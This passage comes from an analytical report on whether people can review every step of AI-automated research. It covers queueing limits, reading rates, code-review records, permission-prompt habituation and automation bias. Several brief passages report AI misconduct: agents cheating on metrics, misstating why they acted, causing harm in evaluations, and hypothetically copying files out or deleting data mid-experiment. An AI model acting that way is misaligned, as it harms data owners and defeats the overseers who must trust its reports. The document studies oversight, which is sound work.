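The first request in a batch of 50 has to wait for the last to arrive, though at 3,000 requests a day this takes only 24 minutes. A bigger drawback is that a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on the batch has only 36 seconds for each experiment. That is reasonable when the 50 are variations on one proposal, but if they are unrelated, the reviewer is giving blanket authorization to experiments that arrived in the same half hour.

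Reviewers can also use the standard queueing theory rule for ranking requests, which is to divide the cost of an hour's delay by the length of the review and start with the highest result. Suppose the 1,000-processor run needs a one-hour review and arrives together with a five-minute experiment that needs a ten-minute review. Reviewing the small experiment first leaves the large run idle for ten more minutes, which costs $333, while reviewing the large run first delays the small experiment by an hour, which costs $2.

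Ranking requests does not increase the number that reviewers can answer. If 20 reviewers receive 3,000 requests a day, they can answer 720, and the 2,280 lowest-ranked requests never get an answer. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than the rest. If so, a program that could pick out the best 720 would keep most of its progress. Another interviewee doubted that anyone can get much better at choosing experiments, because the results are so noisy.

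The cost of delay measures what the company loses, which can be very different from how dangerous a step is. Ranking steps by this cost puts the most expensive training runs first, so at least many of the most consequential steps reach a reviewer early. However, the company also loses the most money for every extra hour the reviewer spends on those steps. A change to an agent's permissions might use no computing power and come last.

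### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Suppose a research project used to take 50 hours, including five hours of human approval. If AI does the other 45 hours of work 12 times as fast, the project takes 8.75 hours, a total speed-up of 5.7 times. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the total speed-up is 9.2 times. The speed-up can never reach 10 times while approval takes five hours.

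In METR's assessment of Anthropic, staff reported 12-fold productivity, while benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Amdahl's law would produce a gap of this kind. According to The Indian Express, the staff figure was double what it had been a few months earlier with an older model. If the staff and benchmark figures measured the same thing, Amdahl's law would put the accelerated share of the work at about 52%, and the doubling from six to 12 would have raised the total speed-up only from about 1.8 to 1.9.

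This fit is only a loose illustration. The polls are weak evidence, and the two figures have different baselines. The staff figure is relative to having no AI, while the 1.9 is relative to a period when researchers already used some. The remaining 48% also isn't necessarily human work, since much of it could be time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

Forethought's interviewees thought that waiting for experiments would be the main limit. They considered a company whose AI systems supplied 900 times its present intellectual labor, and estimated that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. (The authors warn that five people from their own professional networks are a small and biased sample.) Their range also makes it possible to estimate what an approval stage would cost. Take a piece of research that lasts 40 hours today:

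| Speed-up without approval | Time needed | With a two-hour approval | Remaining speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 hours | 22 hours | 1.8 times |
| 20 times | 2 hours | 4 hours | 10 times |

The same two-hour wait for approval removes a tenth of a small speed-up but half of a large one. An approval stage that seems harmless now could therefore become the main limit on research as the other stages get faster. Companies would then have more reason to shorten or remove it.

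All of this applies only if the research has to wait for approval. The loss is smaller when other useful work can go on in the meantime, as in the loop with 13 experiments in progress.

### Delay as a purpose of approval

Many people who build AI now think that slower progress would be a benefit. On that view, delaying research is part of an approval rule's purpose and not only a drawback. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that capabilities could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It says society may need the "option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

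They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, describes the statement that way. According to experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

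Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He believes they can learn much from today's models, and that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

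The reasoning in the statement and in Amodei's September essay can support approval of every experiment, though neither proposes it. If the danger is that research moves faster than people can understand it, a rule that ties its speed to the number of steps people can examine addresses that directly, and nobody has to guess a safe speed. If 20 reviewers can follow 720 experiments a day, the program runs 720, and a company that wants more must first pay for more oversight. A rule that binds every company would also remove much of the competitive penalty for waiting. Finally, waiting mostly postpones experiments, while the loss of control over an AI system might be permanent.

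This is a serious argument, and it weakens the complaint that approval is slow. The problem is that a company can raise its limit more cheaply by having its existing reviewers decide faster than by hiring more. Cutting reviews from ten minutes to two would let the same 20 people approve 3,600 experiments a day, more than the program runs. Unless someone checked the quality of the reviews, the company could remove the speed limit this way without breaking the rule.

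Unless reviewers rank the requests, a queue also delays research regardless of risk, so a trivial adjustment to the learning rate waits as long as a change that lets an agent reach other computers. At 99% utilization, a lone reviewer's requests spend 990 of their 1,000 minutes waiting and only 10 under review. Amodei wants to use the extra time for alignment work, but a rule that covers every experiment would also delay any alignment experiments.

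A deliberate wait before a few large steps avoids most of these problems. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says this delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

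The effect of such a wait depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a company finishes one every 30 days and each is needed to build the next. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 44 days and cuts the number of models by about a third. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it by two thirds to three quarters. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model continues doing research during the wait.

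Some signatories of the July statement doubt that deliberate pacing would work well. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called such pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

A fixed wait needs no reviewers, so it cannot create a backlog, and a company gains nothing by reviewing carelessly. But a model can go unused for 14 days without anyone examining it. The wait gives people time to find a reason to refuse, and a rule that requires human approval would still have to make someone responsible for examining the model.

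## What share of changes people review: reading rates and code review records

The queueing calculations assumed that a reviewer needs ten minutes for each request. Whether that is realistic depends on how much code there is to read and how fast people can read it while still noticing mistakes. Software engineers measured reading speed long before AI agents existed, and more recent records from companies and public projects show what reviewers do when AI tools multiply the amount of code. At one company, reviewers commented on about as many changes as before, while most of the extra changes were approved without comment or got no human review.

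### Reading speed and defects found

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers followed a method that includes reviewing their own work. They found that faster reviews removed fewer defects, even after controlling for developer ability. Reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in the code, so even a careful review could miss nearly half.

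A 2006 study at Cisco found a somewhat higher limit. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews, covering every change to a conferencing product before it entered the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. It also recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at once and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

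The company that sold the reviewing software ran this study. It measured review quality by defects found per 1,000 lines, which can't distinguish a fast review of clean code from a fast review that missed every defect. The direction of the result agrees with the findings of Kemerer and Paulk, who controlled for more alternative explanations, but the exact limits deserve less trust.

One Cisco finding is relevant to agents, which can attach an explanation to every change they submit. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the code before review, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After examining 300 of these reviews, the researchers favored the first possibility, because many reviewers argued with the notes or raised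 problems elsewhere in the code. That is reassuring about human authors, but an agent may write its explanation without rechecking the code, and a reviewer with ten minutes is strongly tempted to read the explanation instead of the code.

### Code review at Google before AI agents

Google required review of every change to its main code long before AI agents wrote any of it. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, examined the logs of about nine million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016. Developers committed about 20,000 changes on an average workday. The median time to approval was under four hours, compared with 15 to 20 hours in earlier research on several projects at Microsoft and elsewhere.

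So people can approve thousands of changes a day, but Google had more than 25,000 authors and reviewers to do it, which works out to less than one change per person per day. In the example program, 20 reviewers would have 3,000 experiments to review, or 150 each.

Google's changes were also small. The median change altered 24 lines, and more than a tenth altered only one. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week on reviewing, which works out to roughly 40 minutes per change. This estimate is crude because the two medians come from different periods and the time includes discussion with the author, but it suggests that ten minutes per change is not a generous allowance.

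An early employee who helped introduce code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find defects. All 44 developers surveyed about a recent change considered code review valuable in general, but only two said the comments on that change had found a bug. Most changes at Google received no comment beyond the approval itself.

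These figures come from reviews in which the author of each change was a colleague who understood it and could answer questions. In that respect they are a poor model for approving AI self-improvement, because when an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to understand the code.

### The share the example program could review

The example program's reviewers have a combined 120 hours a day, enough to spend ten minutes each on 24% of the experiments, as calculated earlier. Checking the ten-minute figure against reading speeds requires assuming a length for each change. That length could be 24 lines, the median at Google, or 66 lines, the median for AI-written changes at a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

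| Lines per change | Reading speed (lines an hour) | Time per change | Experiments reviewed per day | Share of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 200 | 7 minutes | 1,000 | 33% |
| 24 | 500 | 3 minutes | 2,500 | 83% |
| 66 | 200 | 20 minutes | 364 | 12% |
| 66 | 500 | 8 minutes | 909 | 30% |

To cover all 3,000 experiments at 66 lines each, the reviewers would have to read 1,650 lines an hour, well above the speed at which the Cisco researchers concluded that nobody is really reading. At 24 lines each, they would have to read 600 lines an hour, which is below that speed but still above the recommended limit of 400 to 500.

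Some experiments would need less time than this. If an agent changes a single number in a training file, a reviewer who knows the file can judge the one-line change quickly. But the table includes only the time to read the changed lines. A reviewer also has to understand the surrounding code and work out what the agent is trying to do, which can take longer than the reading.

Six hours of reviewing a day is also an optimistic assumption. Google's developers spent about three hours a week reviewing, though they had other work, and the Cisco researchers found that concentration fades after about an hour. If the 20 reviewers could review well for only three hours a day, every share in the table would halve.

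Reviewing only the kept changes is much easier. Spending an hour on each of the 90 would take 90 of the 120 reviewer hours, a utilization of 75%. In an hour, a reviewer can read 200 lines at the slower speed, about three times the length of a typical AI-written change. People can therefore review every kept change in the example program properly, although based on Kemerer and Paulk's results, they would still miss many of the defects.

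### Harm during an experiment

Requiring approval only for kept changes doesn't prevent damage that an agent does while an experiment is running. Suppose an agent writes a training script that also copies files to an outside server, or deletes a shared dataset to free up disk space. If the score doesn't improve, the agent restores the previous code and the change never reaches a reviewer, even though the files have already been copied or deleted.

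The same problem affects experiments whose changes are kept, because a reviewer sees those changes only after the experiments have run. Rejecting a change keeps it out of the training recipe but can't undo anything the agent did to other systems before the review.

This risk has already caused harm. Bodkin and colleagues cite two sets of incidents from 2026 involving then-unreleased models: one between OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, and three "real-world incidents" in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. In an evaluation, as in a discarded experiment, the developer wants only the score, so requiring approval for kept changes could not have prevented the damage.

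A program could deal with this by running experiments on isolated machines without network access or valuable data. Reviewers would approve the isolation once and each kept change individually. Waiting to review changes until they are kept is reasonable only if the isolation works, and reviewers won't be able to tell from those changes that it has failed.

### Human review at a company that doubled its output

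He et al. tracked what reviewers actually did at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a code change that its author submits for review before merging it into the shared code.) The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

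The company shared its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer began using AI tools, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because other methods gave smaller effects of adoption and developers chose when to start.

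The company's monthly pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, partly because there were more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many pull requests. The median length of a pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. By the end of this period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review, in which an AI system examines the change, rose from about 19% to 84% and overtook human review within months of the mandate.

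The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing quickly. The table below applies them to that growth, from 100 pull requests at the start to 310 at the end. The results are approximate because they assume that the starting percentages describe early 2025.

| Type of review | At the start, out of 100 | At the end, out of 310 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
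| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Automated review, with or without a human one | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

The number of reviews with comments grew by about as much as the number of reviewers. He et al. found the same pattern for individuals. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have used all of it.

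A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say, as presumably happened often at Google. But the added changes were longer than the old ones and were mostly features and bug fixes, so there is no obvious reason a smaller share of them would deserve a remark. Some of the new silent approvals were probably nominal, but we can't tell from the records how many.

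Reading all the changed code carefully, at 200 lines an hour, had become almost impossible. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the mandate and 12,500 in April 2026. If developers had shared the reading equally, each would have needed 26 hours a month before the mandate and 63 in April 2026, on top of their own work. Even 26 hours is about twice what Google's developers spent on review.

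#### How the company kept up

Waiting times for merged pull requests rose with volume through 2025, as queueing theory predicts. The 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 even though volume was still rising.

Overall waiting times fell because fewer pull requests received a written human comment, not because reviewers became faster. For pull requests that did receive one, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the increase. Late in the period, the company also began to route some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

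Something similar would happen to a per-step approval rule if nobody enforced the quality of the approvals. As requests kept coming, the company shortened the queue by requiring less of each review. A third of its changes ended up with no human review, even though the company hadn't decided to abandon it.

Volume may not be the only cause of the review trends. The company counted merged pull requests toward its target, so a reviewer who refused one held down a number that management tracked. The company also chose to buy and deploy AI reviewers, and might have done so even if its human reviewers had had time to spare. He et al. treat the trends as descriptive because they come from a single company with no comparison group. If the company had penalized careless approval, the same reviewers might well have behaved differently, and it would have had to merge fewer changes.

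### Whether quality suffered

In the company's defense, nothing seems to have broken. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. The share of proposed pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-written change, but they were also more likely, by nearly the same amount, to open a new feature. They were busier in general, with no sign that they were spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

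This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also raises the possibility that the missing reviews had not been catching many problems, which would weaken the case for more human approval. Google's survey, in which two of 44 developers reported a bug found by review, supports the same possibility.

But these measures all depend on somebody noticing a problem. Developers reverse a change when they discover it was bad, and people who read less code may discover this less often. The merge rate is an even weaker measure, because lenient reviewers would keep it high. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

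Measures taken after release are more informative. McIntosh and colleagues' 2014 study of three open-source projects, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release. The study was observational and covered code written by people, so it doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason not to treat stable reversal rates as proof that review was useless.

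The comparison with AI research is harder to make because customers complain when a customer-support product fails, whereas a flaw in a training recipe can pass into a model without producing any error. Bodkin and colleagues warn that the flaw may then be undetectable and that fixing it means retraining the model. The company's records also don't measure how well review works against an agent that deliberately hides something, since nobody tested for that.

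### Review of public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trends in AI development on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories (code projects) belonging to 224 organizations. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before agents were in common use. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

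The merged pull requests fall into three groups. The first comes from "fleet operators", 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, which usually takes automation. The second group contains the other pull requests with traces of an AI tool, such as a signature the tool adds, and the third contains those without. Many tools leave no trace, so the third group certainly includes some AI-written code.

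| Type of pull request | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | 1.4 |
| Fleet operator | 44–55% | 20% | 0.8 |

Across all groups, the share of merged pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Nearly all of the decline came from the two groups associated with automation, especially the fleets. People reviewed ordinary pull requests about as often as before. Fleet operators merged 15% of the June total but nearly 40% of the pull requests that no person reviewed.

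Bodkin and colleagues define fleets by volume alone, so fleets are not the same as AI agents. They did not check what the fleets' pull requests contained, and some may be routine updates that need little review. The set of projects in the data also changed. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June 2026, about the same as the low end of the range in early 2024. Much of the fall to 20% therefore comes from projects that joined the data later, which may never have reviewed this kind of change.

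#### Volume per person

The gap between AI-written and other pull requests is about eight percentage points when every pull request counts equally, as in the table. With this weighting, a project that merges thousands of AI-written changes has a large effect on the gap, even if only a few people work on it.

Bodkin and colleagues also averaged review rates across repositories, weighting each by its number of core committers, the people who regularly contribute code. The gap nearly disappears in this average. In June 2026, the rates were 78.1% with detected AI use and 78.2% without.

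The two results are compatible if AI-written changes go unreviewed mainly in projects that merge many of them per team member. In most projects with a sizable team, people review AI-written code as often as any other code. He and colleagues found something similar within their company. For the same author in the same month, AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than those not written by AI. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

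The more likely problem with reviewing AI-written code is how much of it each reviewer has to check. Reviewers apparently don't approve code more readily because an AI wrote it. Too much code per reviewer is the worse problem for automated research, where a few people may supervise a very large number of agents.

#### Comments per line

Reviewers now write fewer comments per line of code across all three groups. In early 2024, they wrote about four comments per 1,000 lines on reviewed pull requests outside the fleets. By June 2026, the rate was 54% below that level for those without detected AI use and 64% below it for those with AI use. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of declining attention.

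Most of the fall in comments per changed line comes from longer pull requests. The data imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to 600. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. AI-written pull requests also received about 1.1 comments each.

A falling number of comments on longer changes suggests thinner review, because a longer change normally gives reviewers more to discuss. At Google, the average number of comments rose with the length of the change, up to about 1,250 lines. How worrying the fall is still depends on what the extra lines contain. The line count includes generated files, which nobody needs to read line by line, and AI tools may use more lines for the same job.

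Public projects may not resemble the private work of a large AI company. Many have volunteer contributors, and contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI. The public has only statements about work inside the companies.

### Accounts from inside AI companies

Executives and staff at the leading companies have publicly described their own review practices, and Bodkin and colleagues collect several of these statements. These are self-reports, not backed by published counts of how many changes a person read.

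In its June 2026 account of automated research, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May. It predicted that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck". The forecast leaves open whether Anthropic would respond by slowing the writing or reducing the review. The account also quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and they can't explain why.

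A month later Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a scale of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, automated reviews and controls on agents' inputs do most of the checking, and people manage only by exception, which means they look at cases flagged as unusual. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people "monitor by exception".

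Monitoring by exception is incompatible with per-step approval because ordinary steps proceed without anyone looking at them. In the terms used here, it combines blanket authorization with automated review. If Cherny's description is accurate, a rule requiring human approval of every kept change would force Anthropic to reverse direction. But he has a commercial interest in that description, since his product sells better if companies believe this way of working is the natural next stage.

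Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models drive. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he added. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

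Selsam was writing to warn people, so he may have chosen striking examples, and two researchers can't speak for a company. Still, neither had an obvious reason to invent an admission that reflects badly on his own work. Their accounts describe less review than the customer-support company's records, which show that people still reviewed two thirds of the changes.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. If so, Google has kept, at least in form, the review practice that Sadowski and colleagues studied a decade earlier. His statement does not show how long engineers spend on each change or how often they reject one. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company publishes measurements of how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

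## Experiments and usage data on people who approve repeatedly

The example program's 20 reviewers have enough hours to read every kept change, but they may not spend those hours reading. Company records can't show whether they do, because careful and careless approvals can look the same in them. In an experiment, researchers can plant a bad case and see who lets it through. Such experiments have mostly found that people are more likely to miss a bad case when bad cases are rare, and that they look less closely at a prompt the more often it appears. Few participants did anything like AI research, so the size of these effects in AI research is uncertain.

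### Searching for rare problems

Most of what an agent proposes is presumably harmless, so an approver is looking for something rare. The psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this kind of search in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, much as a security officer checks X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

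Some of these misses may be keypress errors. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer in a 2007 experiment, most of the effect disappeared, so the participants had apparently seen the target and pressed the usual key anyway. Wolfe's group then used harder pictures and found that the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. A flaw in a training recipe is harder to see than a tool in a picture, so an undo button would probably let people correct only some of their misses.

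Trained experts also miss more when targets are rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. That session differed from a normal working day in other ways too, but the study is the best evidence here about trained people doing their own job.

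Cutting the number of requests gives reviewers more time for each one but doesn't make harmful requests more common. If one kept change in 1,000 is harmful, the example program produces one about every 11 days. Each reviewer checks four or five changes a day, so would see a harmful one about every 220 days.

### Approval rates and missed harm

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the example program's 3,000 daily experiment requests include three harmful ones. An approver who catches half of these approves an average of 1.5 a day, or 45 in 30 days. The table compares this approver with two others, assuming that none of them refuses a harmless request.

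| Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful approvals per 3,000 requests | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 99.90% |
| Half | 1.5 | 99.95% |
| None | 3 | 100% |

The approval rates of the perfect approver and the useless one differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. A lower rate doesn't prove care either, because someone who refused 3% of requests at random would still let through nearly all the harm. Judging an approver requires knowing which requests deserved refusal.

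### Repeated warnings and permission prompts

In a 2014 experiment, security researcher Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed its text. The share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after more repetitions as after fewer. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation.

Coding agents produce many such prompts. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or modified a file, and users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%. As the table above shows, careful users could produce either figure if most commands were harmless.

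The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do refuse some requests. However, a person can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design. Users also see a plan before the work starts, and it concerns a choice they care about, whereas a command prompt interrupts work already in progress.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

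At those catch rates, between 2.5 and 2.9 of the example program's three harmful requests a day would get through. But there are good reasons to expect researchers to catch more. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, and had conceded in an earlier post that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The decline within sessions may not be entirely due to habituation, because people who click quickly are also more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

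Real users also find ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

#### Changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops, with a median of 45 seconds.)

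Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that long use simply makes people passive. But users may interrupt even when there is no danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

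Data from outside the company look similar. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and more often corrected the agent after it had finished. Correcting afterwards works well for ordinary unreleased software, but under a per-step rule it comes too late because the step has already happened.

### Automation bias and accountability

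The agent has usually explained why its proposed change is a good idea, so approving the change means agreeing with a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how people rely on an automated aid in a 1999 experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events that needed action. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

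Professional pilots made the same two kinds of error in a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues with 25 participants. Some also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. An approver who is asked later why a request looked safe may therefore give an honest but wrong account, so interviews are a poor way to audit approvals.

Making people accountable can reduce automation errors, but it did not do so in every experiment. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation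 errors.

This suggests that an approval rule should hold reviewers responsible for whether their decisions were right. Measuring them by how many requests they clear would probably have the opposite effect. The software company that He and colleagues studied set a similar target, for merged changes, and its approvals without comment rose.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

The students, pilots and paid testers in these experiments differ from researchers who judge changes to AI systems. None of the experiments gave AI researchers a set of proposed training changes and counted how many harmful ones they approved. Professional developers who use coding agents every week are a closer comparison, but studies of them mostly describe their habits rather than measure how many errors they catch.

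Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into planning beforehand and checking the results, and they used shortcuts when checking. Several treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

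Either shortcut could let a bad change into a training recipe. An agent can depart from its plan, and one developer estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time, sounding as confident as when it was right. A good score is even weaker evidence than a passing test if the agent has found a way to cheat on the metric, as agents did in Si and colleagues' research system.

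Developers can read everything an agent writes, but it is tiring. One developer in the interviews approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others pointed out that the reviewer has to start again after each correction, since the agent may have changed something else while fixing the problem. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed too few people to estimate how common each habit is, and agents have improved considerably since 2025.

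In larger data sets, people also focus more on the plan than on its execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers focus their supervision on the plan so that they have less to supervise later.

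Approving only the plan is a reasonable way to direct an assistant. It suits large training runs fairly well, because people can study the plan for days before they commit the hardware. But if a code change will be kept, the reviewer has to judge the code itself, because approving only the plan comes close to authorizing whatever the agent does next.

### AI use and code comprehension

Approvers can refuse a change for a good reason only if they understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI assistance affects that understanding. They randomly assigned 52 mostly junior developers to work with or without an AI assistant while learning Trio, a Python library new to all of them. After two coding tasks, everyone took a quiz on what they had just used, including debugging questions.

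The developers with AI scored 17% lower (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010) and did not finish significantly faster. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and values near 0.8 are conventionally considered large. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who used the AI to ask about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use the AI, so stronger learners may simply have asked better questions.

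The experiment tested beginners in one library a few minutes after they used it. It didn't test whether experts lose skills they already have, and nobody in it reviewed an agent's work. Other results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment closer to automated research. Coding agents helped people finish a first task but reduced their comprehension of the code, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent.

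Reviewers may therefore learn from a review if they question the agent about its change, but they probably learn little if they only accept finished code. This matters more over time, because a research group that has stopped writing its own code will eventually have to train new reviewers on agent-written code.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

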